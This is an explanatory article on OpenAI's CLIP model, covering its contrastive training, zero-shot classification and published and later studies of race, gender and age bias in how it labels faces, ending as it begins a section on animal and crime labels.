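# CLIP and the bias analyses its developers published

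## How CLIP learns from captions and classifies images

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI announced in January 2021. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together so that an image and its caption end up with similar lists. A user can then type any category names, such as "dog" and "cat", and sort images into those categories without collecting labelled examples or doing more training. Most earlier computer vision systems sorted images into a fixed list of categories, often the 1,000 in ImageNet, a large set of hand-labelled photographs that researchers use as a standard test.

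The categories can also describe people, such as "doctor", "nanny" or "criminal". OpenAI's researchers tested how CLIP labels people and reported the results in three publications during 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the model in February in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They measured how accurately it assigns race, gender and age labels to faces, how often it puts faces under animal and crime labels, and which occupations and descriptions it attaches to photographs of members of Congress. They also tested it on surveillance footage and on naming celebrities. In March, for *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) searched the image network for single units that respond to one concept in several forms. One such unit responds both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider".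 A follow-up paper by Sandhini Agarwal and colleagues in August dealt only with the bias tests and the model's niche uses.

Most of the percentages in the labelling tests come from one procedure, and some of them change substantially when a user replaces a single word in the list of categories. The procedure follows from how OpenAI trained the model.

### Two encoders and one space

Radford and colleagues trained eight CLIP models with different image encoders, the networks that process images. Five use ResNets, an established design that passes small filters over the picture. Three use Vision Transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and process the sequence of patches much as a language model processes a sequence of words. The names of these three, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, recur in later research. The letter after "ViT" stands for the model's size (base or large),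 and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. The best performer was ViT-L/14 after one extra round of training on larger images, 336 pixels wide. Radford and colleagues mean this version when they write "CLIP" without further detail.

The text encoder is a Transformer like the one OpenAI used for its language model GPT-2. It takes in lower-case text of at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is enough for a caption of a sentence or two.

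Each encoder finishes with a linear projection, a multiplication by a matrix of learned numbers, which brings images and texts to the same length. For ViT-L/14 that length is 768. The resulting list is an embedding, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. The software rescales every arrow to length 1, so only its direction counts. To compare an image u with a text v, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

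cos(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₇₆₈v₇₆₈

This is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because images and texts share one space, CLIP can compare any image with any text, including pairs that nobody has put together before. Some later bias studies stop at this stage and compare the cosines of different groups directly, in tests modelled on psychology's measures of association.

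### The matching task and its loss

OpenAI first tried training a network to write an image's caption word by word. This is hard because people attach all sorts of text to pictures, and no network could guess the exact wording. Radford and colleagues found that a caption-writing model learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted only which words the text contained, regardless of order. They then replaced word prediction with the task of picking out which whole text belongs to which image, which made learning another four times as efficient. This kind of training is called contrastive because the network learns by contrasting true pairs with false ones.

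Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs. The encoders embed all the images and texts, and the software computes the cosine similarity between every image embedding and every text embedding. This gives a square table of a little over a billion cells, in which only the 32,768 cells on the diagonal belong to pairs that occurred together. Training increases the similarities on the diagonal and decreases the others.

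A single number, the loss, measures how far the model is from doing this well. Write s(i, j) for the cosine between image i and text j, and α for a positive scale factor. For the images, the loss is

L(images) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log ( exp(α·s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(α·s(i, j)) )

In words: take one image, multiply its cosine with each of the N texts by α, and exponentiate. Divide the value for the true text by the sum of the values for all N texts. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption. Its negative logarithm is close to zero when the probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls. Average this over all images. The same sum with the roles exchanged measures how well each text finds its image:

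L(texts) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log ( exp(α·s(j, j)) / Σᵢ exp(α·s(i, j)) )

The full loss is the mean of the two, L = (L(images) + L(texts)) / 2. This type of negative logarithm is called cross-entropy, and the loss is symmetric because it treats images and texts alike. If every cosine in the table were equal, each fraction would be 1/32,768 and the loss would be log 32,768, about 10.4, the same as for pure guessing. Training lowers the loss from there by adjusting the numbers inside both encoders.

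The scale α equals 1/τ, where τ is called the temperature. It is needed because cosines only range from −1 to 1. Without scaling, a correct match with a cosine of 1 would get only about 7.4 times the weight of an incorrect one with a cosine of −1 after exponentiation, which is far too little when there are 32,767 incorrect candidates. Radford and colleagues trained α along with the model's other parameters. They started τ at 0.07, which makes α about 14, and capped α at 100 because training became unstable above that.

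The loss falls whenever the encoders use a pattern that links pictures to their captions, whether or not the captions are true, fair or relevant to the pictures. Suppose captions on the web mention crime more often beside photographs of one group of people than another. An encoder that has learned this pattern will match those captions somewhat better than one that has not, and the training procedure does not distinguish it from the pattern that links fur and whiskers to the word "cat".

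### The 400 million pairs

The regularities the model could learn depend on its training pairs. OpenAI built its own collection, named WIT for WebImageText, because existing ones were too small or too poorly captioned. Two hand-captioned sets had about 100,000 training photographs each. YFCC100M, a public collection, has 100 million photographs from Flickr, but many of their "titles" are file names generated by cameras. Only 15 million photographs remained after Radford and colleagues kept those with a title or description in English.

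To build WIT, the researchers searched publicly available internet sources for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 search terms. The core of the list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They added pairs of words that occur together unusually often, the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, and any remaining entries of WordNet, a dictionary-like database that groups English words by meaning. They took at most 20,000 image-text pairs for any one term, to keep the most common subjects from dominating. The total was 400 million pairs, an average of 800 per term, so most terms must have stayed far below the limit. WIT also includes the filtered Flickr photographs, which make up 3.7 per cent of the dataset. It has about as many words as the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2.

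The cap balances subjects, such as "kettle" and "sunset", but not the people in the pictures or what the captions say about them. Radford and colleagues describe the pairs as "unfiltered and uncurated" and write that CLIP models learn many social biases from them. OpenAI has never released WIT, so outside researchers have had to audit public substitutes.

### From label names to a classifier

A model trained to match images with captions can also classify images if the user phrases the categories as captions. OpenAI's January 2021 announcement, *CLIP*, gives the example of sorting photographs of dogs and cats. The user writes one caption for each animal, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the caption that fits each photograph better. OpenAI calls this zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples of the categories.

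1. The user writes down the label set, the full list of categories among which the model must choose.
2. A template turns each label into a short caption. The default is "A photo of a {label}."
3. The text encoder computes one embedding per caption. These stay fixed for all the images that follow.
4. The image encoder computes the embedding of the image.
5. The software takes the cosine of the image with each caption and multiplies it by α.
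6. A softmax converts the results into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the sum over all labels, as in the training loss, so the probabilities add up to 100 per cent.
7. The label with the highest probability is the answer.

The template is there because the texts in WIT, CLIP's training data, are rarely a single word, so a bare label is an unusual input. A bare label can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate categories for construction cranes and the birds called cranes. In a list of pets, "boxer" means a dog, but the text encoder receives only the label and may place it nearer to an athlete. Radford and colleagues report that the default template alone raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. More specific templates helped on other datasets, for instance "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." They also wrote 80 templates for ImageNet, such as "a photo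 of a big {label}", and averaged the 80 embeddings for each label into one, which added another 3.5 points.

These gains came without any change to the model or the images, so two people who test CLIP on the same photographs can get different results if one writes "a photo of a thief" and the other writes "thief". OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that the classifiers can be sensitive to wording and sometimes need trial and error.

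### A worked example

For example, CLIP might compare a photograph of a mug on a table with the labels "mug", "bowl" and "kettle". If the cosines were 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21 (invented numbers), multiplying them by α at its ceiling of 100 would give 26, 24 and 21. A softmax depends only on the differences between these values, so 26 can be subtracted from each. The exponentials are then exp(0) = 1 for the mug, exp(−2) = 0.135 for the bowl and exp(−5) = 0.007 for the kettle. Dividing each by their sum, 1.142, gives the mug 87.6 per cent, the bowl 11.8 per cent and the kettle 0.6 per cent.

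The user then adds a fourth label, "teacup", whose cosine with the same photograph is 0.27. Its weight relative to the mug's is exp(1) = 2.718, which raises the sum to 3.860.

| Label | Cosine | Probability with three labels | Probability with four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 0.26 | 87.6% | 25.9% |
| bowl | 0.24 | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| kettle | 0.21 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| teacup | 0.27 | not listed | 70.4% |

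The scale factor α turned a gap of 0.02 between the cosines for mug and bowl, which can range from −1 to 1, into a probability ratio of more than seven to one. With the α used at the start of training, about 14, the same three cosines would have given the mug only about 45 per cent. The ranking of the labels would have been the same, since multiplying by a positive number never changes an order. The scale factor therefore has no effect on a study that reports only the top label, but it matters a great deal when a study counts every label above a probability threshold.

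The mug's probability fell from 87.6 to 25.9 per cent although neither the photograph nor its cosine with "a photo of a mug" had changed. The probability measures only how well a label matches the photograph compared with the other labels on the list. Adding a label reduces the probabilities of all the old ones by the same proportion, so the ratio between mug and bowl stayed at 7.4 to 1. But a new label can still leave an old one with no images, because CLIP's answer is the label with the highest probability. Any photograph previously labelled "mug" is now labelled "teacup" if "teacup" scores even slightly higher.

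The classifier always picks a label, even when none fits. If it compares a photograph of a bicycle with the original three labels, the cosines might be 0.17 for the mug, 0.16 for the bowl and 0.15 for the kettle, all lower than the worst match in the earlier case. The softmax still gives 66.5 per cent to the mug, 24.5 to the bowl and 9.0 to the kettle, so the classifier labels the bicycle "mug" with apparently moderate confidence. Adding a label such as "none of these" does not solve the problem, because it is another text with its own cosine, which need not be the highest when the others fit badly. Radford and colleagues list as a limitation that CLIP can choose only among the concepts in the label set, whereas a system that writes captions could produce an answer outside it.

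### Accuracy in 2021, and the linear probe

The best CLIP model put 76.2 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs in the right category out of 1,000, compared with 11.5 per cent for an earlier zero-shot system from 2017. It used none of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples, yet it matched the original ResNet-50, a well-known network trained on all of them. CLIP was weak at counting objects and close to guessing at the distance to the nearest car. On handwritten digits it scored 88 per cent, below a simple statistical classifier fed with raw pixels, and a search of WIT turned up almost no images like them. Radford and colleagues add that they repeatedly checked their progress against large labelled validation sets while developing the model, which a true zero-shot user could not do. Later systems have long overtaken these scores, but CLIP recognised ordinary things well enough for people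 to adopt it, and its accuracy depended heavily on what WIT contained.

Some of the developers' tests on faces use a different method, the linear probe. It requires labelled examples, which the researcher runs through the unchanged image encoder before fitting a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) to the output. This method does not use the text encoder. On ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy was 76.2 per cent with zero-shot classification and 85.4 per cent with a linear probe. The probe was also more accurate on most other datasets, typically by 10 to 25 points.

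Comparing a probe with the zero-shot classifier helps diagnose errors. A probe tests whether the image encoder's output contains the information that separates the categories. A zero-shot test also requires the label's wording to point to that information. If the probe does well on a category and the zero-shot classifier does badly, the likely cause is a poor match between the label's wording and the images. This inference is a little imprecise because, for the Vision Transformers, Radford and colleagues fitted their probes to the features just before the final projection. ViT-L/14 has 1,024 of these features but only 768 in the embedding, so the probe may use information that the projection discards.

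### Class design

Radford and colleagues informally call the choices about how a user defines and arranges the categories "class design". They say that class design, like training data and algorithm design, can create or amplify social bias. Every image classifier involves such choices. In older systems, a few specialists made them once, when they assembled the training set, and changing them meant collecting new examples. Any CLIP user can make them by typing, and Radford and colleagues write that "the model will provide some result".

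In one of the paper's examples, a user gives CLIP pictures from a department store and has it classify shoplifters. If the labels are "shoplifter" and "customer", CLIP assigns every person in every picture to whichever label has the higher cosine similarity, even if the pictures contain no evidence of theft. The choice depends on which faces, clothes and postures lie nearer to the word "shoplifter" in a space learned from web captions.

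The fourth label in the mug example shows why class design involves more than offensive words. Adding or removing another label could drastically change how many images CLIP labels "mug". The developers found the same effect with photographs of people: adding the harmless label "child" sharply reduced the share of young faces that CLIP placed under animal and crime labels. An error rate for CLIP on photographs of people therefore applies only to the model, images and label set tested, and a reader needs to know all three to interpret it.

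### FairFace

Most of the developers' face tests use images from FairFace, a dataset by Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo of the University of California, Los Angeles. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built it to correct a heavy skew towards White faces in the public face datasets of the time. It has 108,501 images, roughly balanced over seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Each image is also labelled with one of two genders and an age group.

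Most of FairFace's pictures come from YFCC100M, the Flickr collection that also fed into WIT. The researchers detected faces in a random sample, labelled 7,125 of them, and used these to estimate the demographic make-up of each country's photographs. They then adjusted how many images they drew from each country, and left out the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. The photographs are everyday snapshots with varied lighting, angles and expressions, and some faces are only 50 pixels across. Since WIT and FairFace share a source, CLIP may have trained on some of FairFace's photographs. This probably matters little, because the Flickr captions were not FairFace's labels, and Radford and colleagues found that overlap between WIT and 35 other test sets rarely shifted accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

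Three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged the race, gender and age of each face in FairFace. The people photographed did not supply this information themselves. The researchers kept a label if at least two workers agreed. If all three differed, the image went to three more workers, and the researchers discarded it if those did not agree either. They then trained a model on the labels, ran it over the dataset, and rechecked by hand the images where its output differed from the workers' labels. FairFace therefore records how a face looks to strangers. When a paper writes that CLIP got someone's race "right", it means that the model's answer matched these strangers' judgment.

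Kärkkäinen and Joo write that race "is not a discrete concept" and needs to be defined before anyone collects data. They began with the US Census categories, counted Latino as a race although many treat it as an ethnicity, and separated groups that they thought looked clearly distinct. They dropped Native Americans and Hawaiian and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. In the 2021 version, they name the annotators' subjectivity as a drawback of the method. They considered skin colour as a more objective substitute but rejected it as the main measure because it varies with lighting and cannot distinguish, for example, East Asian from White faces. They also excluded everyone under 20 from their own test of commercial gender classifiers because they found the children's gender often unclear, though the dataset includes gender labels for those children.

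CLIP's developers, Radford and colleagues, write that classifying people by race and gender is inherently problematic and that FairFace omits entire large demographic groups, "effectively erasing such categories". They used FairFace's seven race and two gender categories to compare their results with earlier work, and state that they do not mean to endorse the scheme.

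## Race, gender and age labels on faces

Radford and colleagues began their bias tests by checking how often CLIP's labels for faces matched those in FairFace. They tested CLIP zero-shot, by having it choose among captions that name a race, a gender or an age group, and also with a linear probe trained on FairFace's labelled faces. They compared both versions with two other systems: the model that Kärkkäinen and Joo had trained on FairFace, and a linear probe on a network trained to predict hashtags for Instagram pictures. The table gives the percentage of faces for which each system's label matched FairFace's. "Other" combines the six remaining race categories.

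| System | Race: White | Race: other | Gender: White | Gender: other | Age: White | Age: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 58.3 | 91.3 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 57.1 | 54.3 |
| CLIP, linear probe | 93.4 | 92.8 | 96.5 | 97.7 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| FairFace model | 93.7 | 75.4 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| Instagram network, linear probe | 90.8 | 87.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |

CLIP did best on gender. Its zero-shot classifier was more than 95 per cent accurate for every race category, from 95.9 per cent for White faces to 98.0 per cent for Indian and Middle Eastern ones. When each category is split into men and women, the lowest of the fourteen figures is 95.3 per cent, for White women. Classifiers trained on some earlier face datasets had far larger gaps between groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a network on LFWA+, a public set of mostly White faces from newspapers, and tested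 it on new pictures. It correctly identified the gender of 97.4 per cent of Black men, but only 43.2 per cent of Black women.

The small differences between groups in CLIP's gender scores are less reliable than the high average. An undated online research note, *CLIP FairFace Classification*, repeated the test with ViT-L/14 and got an average of 95.1 per cent, compared with 97.0 in the CLIP paper. OpenAI's exact prompts are unknown, so the note used simple ones such as "a photo of a black woman". Black faces had the lowest score in this test (93.2 per cent) and White faces the second lowest (94.4), whereas White faces had the lowest in the developers' table. Changing the prompts or model version can therefore shift the scores by as much as the differences between groups.

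The age scores are low, but they count near misses as errors. FairFace has nine age groups, most of them ten years wide, so a system that puts a 41-year-old among people in their thirties gets that face wrong. The race scores are harder to interpret. The zero-shot classifier matched the label of only 58.3 per cent of White faces, while the probe, which used the same image encoder, matched 93.4 per cent.

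### What counted as the right race

Radford and colleagues warn in a footnote that the FairFace model used only two race classes, "White" and "Non-White", which makes its scores hard to compare with CLIP's. The two race scores they quote for that model, 93.7 and 75.4 per cent, appear in Kärkkäinen and Joo's paper, but Kärkkäinen and Joo note that the second comes from a test with four races: White, Black, Asian and Indian. Either way, the FairFace model had an easier task than choosing among seven categories, so its row in the table is a weak baseline for race.

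CLIP's own 91.3 per cent is similarly uncertain, because Radford and colleagues do not state whether a Latino face that CLIP labelled "Middle Eastern" counted as right on the grounds that both categories are non-White. Kärkkäinen and Joo's results make it likely that it did. When they tested their model on all seven categories with photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests, it got 24.7 per cent of Latino faces and 37.6 per cent of Southeast Asian faces right. Matching the exact category for more than 90 per cent of faces in the six non-White groups, without training on FairFace, would be a surprisingly large improvement on those results.

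If any non-White label counted as correct for a non-White face, a classifier that picked labels at random would be right on 14.3 per cent of White faces (one label in seven) and 85.7 per cent of the others (six in seven). CLIP's zero-shot score of 91.3 per cent on non-White faces would then be only slightly better than chance. Its 58.3 per cent on White faces would be partly a result of the choice of labels, because CLIP had to pick "White" over six alternatives, some of which, such as "Middle Eastern" and "Latino", describe faces that can look much like White ones.

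Users of the model may never see the lower zero-shot score for race, because OpenAI's *Model Card*, the summary that accompanies the downloadable model, gives only the linear-probe results. These are about 93 per cent accuracy for race, 63 per cent for age, and 96.5 to 98.4 per cent for gender. The sample code on the same page, however, sets up zero-shot classification, which scored 35 points lower on race for White faces.

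Radford and colleagues also argue against using accuracy to measure fairness. A model may be more accurate than its predecessors and have smaller gaps between groups, and still do more harm to some groups than to others. They give the example of a company that cites high accuracy on under-represented groups to justify facial recognition, then deploys it in ways that affect some groups disproportionately. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) wrote in the follow-up paper, *Evaluating CLIP*, that calling the model with the higher score "better" is inaccurate, and "potentially dangerously so", because the score doesn't account for where and on whom people will use the model. Neither paper measures the impact of a deployed system.

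### Why a caption can miss what the embedding holds

The gap between 58.3 and 93.4 per cent means that the image encoder records the features that lead people to call a face White, and that the race captions fail to pick them out. Both methods are linear classifiers, so one can see where they differ by writing them side by side. For a face with embedding u, the zero-shot classifier gives label k the score

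zₖ = α (tₖ · u)

where tₖ is the embedding of that label's caption and α is the scale factor from training. The probe gives it the score

zₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ

where x is the image encoder's output, and wₖ and bₖ are numbers fitted to labelled faces.

The fitted weights wₖ point in the direction that best separates the groups in FairFace, whereas the direction of the caption embedding tₖ depends on what the text encoder learned from captions on the web. The probe also has an offset bₖ, which raises or lowers a label's score by the same amount for every face. The zero-shot classifier has no offset, so a caption that scores slightly too low for every face will be chosen too rarely.

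Suppose CLIP compares two faces, the first labelled White and the second Latino, with the captions "a photo of a White person" and "a photo of a Latino person". The invented cosines are 0.262 and 0.264 for the first face, and 0.258 and 0.270 for the second. CLIP labels both faces Latino because the Latino caption has the higher cosine each time. But that caption leads by only 0.002 on the first face, compared with 0.012 on the second, so labelling a face Latino only when the lead exceeds 0.007 would get both right. The embeddings distinguish the two faces, and the error comes from setting the threshold at zero.

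For gender, the captions did almost as well as the probe, so the problem does not affect all descriptions of people. A possible explanation for race is that captions seldom state that a White person is White. If a web page shows a White cyclist above the words "a man on a bicycle" and a Black cyclist above "a Black man on a bicycle", training teaches the text encoder to link "Black" with certain faces but does little to link "White" with any. Captions that mention only a person would mostly accompany White faces, so the encoder would link the word "person" with those faces. This explanation is an inference, because WIT is unreleased and outsiders cannot count how often its captions mention each race. Researchers have tested a prediction that follows from it, that CLIP should often choose a caption without a race for White faces but rarely for others.

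### Which faces are just "a person"

Linguists call a form marked when it carries a sign that the ordinary form lacks, as "lioness" does beside "lion". The term also covers social categories, where people tend to mention traits they find unusual and leave out those they take for granted. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) looked for this pattern in CLIP by testing ViT-B/32, then by far the most downloaded version of the model, on the 86,744 faces in FairFace's training set.

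They compared each face with the caption "a photo of a person" and with seven captions of the form "a photo of a [race] person". If the plain caption had a higher cosine similarity to the face than all seven others, they counted the face as unmarked by race. They repeated the test with two gender captions and with nine age captions. The counts did not depend on whether the highest-scoring label matched FairFace's label. To balance the groups, they removed images at random from the larger ones, repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

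The plain caption scored highest for 47.9 per cent of White faces. It scored highest for 5.0 per cent or less of Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces, and for less than 1.5 per cent in each of the last three groups. The figure for Middle Eastern faces was just under 17 per cent. This intermediate figure fits the caption explanation if CLIP represents many Middle Eastern faces much as it does White ones.

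When the choice was between gendered captions and the plain "a photo of a person", CLIP chose the plain caption for 26.7 per cent of male faces and 15.2 per cent of female faces. It did so for 59.0 per cent of boys and 38.1 per cent of girls aged three to nine, but for only 8.5 per cent of women in their thirties. When the alternatives were age captions, it chose the plain caption for 57.9 per cent of people in their thirties, 6.7 per cent of those over 70 and fewer than 1 per cent of children under ten. Women over 30 got an age label more often than men of the same age. Among people in their fifties, CLIP chose the plain caption for 25.3 per cent of women and 47.4 per cent of men.

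These percentages can be compared only within one set of captions, because the plain caption had two alternatives in the gender test, seven in the race test and nine in the age test. They don't show that CLIP marks race more strongly than gender.

Wolfe and Caliskan also made a measurement without any captions. They took all pairs of faces in a group G of n images and averaged the cosines between their embeddings, which they call the group's self-similarity:

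s(G) = (1/(n² − n)) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

Among racial groups, the embeddings of White faces were the least similar to one another, at 0.573, and those of Indian faces the most similar, at 0.626. Black faces were at 0.604. Similarity was 0.566 for men and 0.592 for women, and it was highest for babies, at 0.692. Wolfe and Caliskan take high similarity as a sign that the image encoder gives weight to the trait the group shares. If so, the bias is not confined to the text encoder's handling of the word "White". But babies may have similar embeddings because they look alike, and a group photographed in more varied settings would have lower similarity for reasons unrelated to race. The race gap is also modest, about 0.05 on a scale where identical embeddings score 1.

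A later study removed some of these differences between photographs. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) repeats the markedness test in an appendix, using ViT-B/32 on three sets of adult faces. FairFace and UTKFace contain real photographs. CausalFace contains 18,000 artificial faces, whose makers turned each starting face into Asian, Black and White versions of both genders while keeping the pose, lighting and background as similar as possible. The study also simplified the test by comparing the plain caption only with the caption for the face's own group, so the number of competing labels could not affect the result. The table gives the percentage of faces for which the plain caption scored higher.

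| Faces | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51.15 | 54.12 | 32.58 |
| Black | 1.00 | 3.92 | 2.89 |
| Asian | 0.05 | 3.88 | 4.07 |
| Men | 2.90 | 0.00 | 20.84 |
| Women | 6.63 | 0.00 | 11.59 |

The finding that "White" is the unmarked race in CLIP is much firmer than the finding that "male" is the unmarked gender. The race pattern recurs in all three sets, including the one in which the White and Black versions of a face share their background, so the setting of the photographs cannot be its main cause. The gender pattern recurs only on UTKFace. On CausalFace it is reversed, and on FairFace, where Wolfe and Caliskan had found it, the plain caption never won for either gender. This may be partly because Hausladen and colleagues left out everyone under 20, while children had supplied many of the unmarked faces in the earlier study. But Wolfe and Caliskan also found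 some unmarked adults, so age cannot be the whole reason. Wording may account for the rest, since the plain caption could beat their odd phrase "a photo of a male person" more easily than "a photo of a man". They acknowledge that other prompts might change their results.

### Faces halfway between two groups

If "White" is the default, a face that mixes White and other features might get the other group's label. Under this rule, which social scientists call hypodescent, people assign someone of mixed ancestry to the parent group with the lower social status. Its best-known form in the United States is the "one-drop rule", under which any Black ancestry made a person Black. Psychologists have found traces of hypodescent by showing people computer-blended faces. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan tried a similar experiment on CLIP in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (2022), again with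 ViT-B/32, because of the low zero-shot score on White faces in the CLIP paper.

Wolfe and colleagues began with the Chicago Face Database, a set of studio portraits of 597 people who stated their own race. All face the camera against a white background, and the experiment used only the portraits with a neutral expression. An image generator turned a portrait of an Asian, Black or Latino person into a portrait of a White person of the same gender in 20 equal steps. It found the list of numbers from which it could reproduce each portrait, then moved in a straight line from one list to the other. Each sequence has 21 images, and the eleventh is an even mixture of the two portraits. The researchers made 1,000 sequences for each of six combinations of race and gender.

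For every image, they compared its cosine similarity to the minority caption, such as "a photo of a Black person", with its similarity to "a photo of a White person". The captions did not mention gender. The table gives the percentage of images that were more similar to the minority caption, at three points in the sequence.

| Sequence | 75% minority | 50% minority | 25% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
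| Asian–White women | 98.6 | 89.1 | 52.7 |
| Latina–White women | 92.2 | 75.8 | 50.3 |
| Black–White women | 97.6 | 69.7 | 18.6 |
| Black–White men | 96.5 | 53.8 | 10.8 |
| Asian–White men | 84.4 | 47.2 | 11.1 |
| Latino–White men | 77.4 | 45.2 | 19.9 |

At the midpoint, CLIP gave most of the women's faces the minority label in all three combinations. For Asian–White and Latina–White women, it still did so for about half the images that were three-quarters White. The men's results were close to an even split. Wolfe and colleagues count Black–White men as a fourth case of hypodescent, but at 53.8 per cent the effect is slight. They found no hypodescent for Asian–White and Latino–White men.

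Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP has absorbed an American racial hierarchy from its captions. Its results only partly match the human experiments, which found a stronger effect for men than for women, and for Black than for Asian ancestry. In CLIP the effect appears almost entirely for women, and among women it is weakest for Black ancestry. A midpoint in the generator's numbers also may not look like an even mixture to the eye. The researchers write that experts inspected several thousand of the images and found the sequences suitable, but their human comparison comes from earlier experiments with other faces.

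### Could a weak "White" label produce this?

A simpler explanation is that the cosine similarity between the caption "a photo of a White person" and an image hardly depends on the face. Wolfe and colleagues' own measurements support this. Across the 21,000 images of each combination, the White caption's similarity had a standard deviation of 0.007 to 0.010, about the same as for "a photo of a person" (0.006 to 0.008), while the standard deviation for the minority captions was 0.013 to 0.028. On average, the White caption's similarity stayed nearly level as Black men's faces turned into White men's. Across images, it also correlated with the "person" caption's similarity at 0.60 to 0.82, compared with 0.11 to 0.40 for the minority captions.

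If one label's score hardly changes, the outcome depends on when the other label's score passes it. Suppose the cosine of the minority caption increases in a straight line with the minority share r of the face, as a + b·r, and the White caption has the constant cosine c. The two are equal at

r* = (c − a) / b

and CLIP gives the minority label to every face with a share above r*. With the invented values a = 0.25 and b = 0.05, a White caption at c = 0.275 puts the switch at exactly one half. If c is only 0.01 lower, the switch moves to 30 per cent, and a face at the midpoint counts as a minority face. Nothing in CLIP's training fixes c at the value that would put the switch in the middle. A flat White label at a slightly low level could therefore produce the women's results without any rule about mixed ancestry. At a slightly high level it would produce the opposite.

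Another result from the study fits this account. Wolfe and colleagues added the captions "multiracial", "biracial" and "mixed race" for the Black–White men. The cosines of these captions were highest at the Black end and fell towards the White end, much like the cosine of "Black", whereas they should have peaked at the midpoint if CLIP recognised mixtures. However, "mixed race" had the highest average cosine of all the labels at the intermediate steps, so CLIP's apparent preference for the minority label there depends on using only two labels.

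A weak White label would also explain why White faces scored so low in the zero-shot race test and so often matched the plain "person" caption. It would make White faces more likely to receive any other label on a list. In the developers' test with crime labels, White faces received those labels more often than any other group did.

The men's results show that it cannot be the whole explanation. Men and women had the same White and Asian captions, so their midpoint figures should have been similar if nothing else differed, but they were 89.1 per cent for Asian–White women and 47.2 for Asian–White men. Either the White caption fits women's faces less well than men's, or the minority captions fit women's faces better. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the second could be true because captions describe women's looks more often than men's, which may have made the model more sensitive to the features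 it links with race in women. They also mention that women from minority groups may be rare in the training data.

Some indirect evidence counts against the first possibility. Hausladen and colleagues compared the plain "person" caption with faces from CausalFace and found that it had higher cosines with Asian women than with any other group. Since the White caption tends to follow the plain one, it probably scores fairly high with Asian women too, and the Asian caption must score higher still to be chosen so often. However, these were different faces, and none was mixed. One could check directly by fitting an offset to the White caption on faces of known race and rerunning the sequences. If the women's midpoints fell to about 50 per cent, the level of the White label would be enough to explain the shift. Wolfe and colleagues did not try this, but a more recent study made a similar correction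 for gender.

### Gender from the eyes alone

Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, tested CLIP on whole faces and on small crops around the eyes. Their 11,299 pictures came from Adience, a set of everyday smartphone photographs from Flickr. They wrote ten pairs of captions for each kind of image, such as "a photograph of a male eye" and "a photograph of a female eye", and averaged the ten embeddings for each gender. They labelled the person male if the image's embedding had a higher cosine similarity to the male average than to the female one.

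The three CLIP models the researchers tried identified gender correctly in 92.2 to 95.5 per cent of whole-face pictures, a little below the developers' results on FairFace. With the eye crops, the models still labelled about 98 per cent or more of the men correctly, but only 34 to 55 per cent of the women. CLIP recognised women better from whole-face pictures shrunk to a quarter of their width and height than from full-size eye crops, so the loss of detail in small crops was not the main reason for the errors.

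The scores for the women's eyes had shifted towards "male" but were still mostly lower than the men's. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues therefore moved the boundary from zero to the value that gave the best average accuracy for the two genders on a separate part of the data. With ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy on women from 54.9 to 87.6 per cent and lowered accuracy on men from 98.8 to 82.5 per cent. Overall accuracy rose from 75.6 to 85.3 per cent. A fully trained classifier that used all the image features along with the caption scores reached 86.2 per cent.

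The captions separated men's eyes from women's fairly well, and the error came mainly from where the classifier set the boundary between them. Moving the boundary is the same as adding an offset to one label's score, so adjusting a single number gave most of the improvement that training could. The remaining errors reflect an overlap between men's and women's scores, which no boundary can remove. The researchers needed several thousand faces with known gender labels to find the right boundary, and someone who uses CLIP as a zero-shot classifier normally has none.

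## Animal and crime labels on faces

A CLIP user can use any words as categories, including insults. Agarwal and colleagues included insults to see whether the model would apply them to some groups of people more often than to others. They call such results denigration harms, which they define as "offensive or disparaging outputs by the model", and cite a 2017 lecture by the scholar Kate Crawford. Denigration is a kind of representational harm, which is harm from how a system portrays people, even if nobody loses a job or a loan because of it.

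The experiment, which also appears in the CLIP paper, is the best known of the developers' bias tests. It found that CLIP put an animal label on 14 per cent of Black faces, a figure that is often repeated. It also found that CLIP put crime labels most often on White and Indian faces, which is less well known.

### The 21 labels

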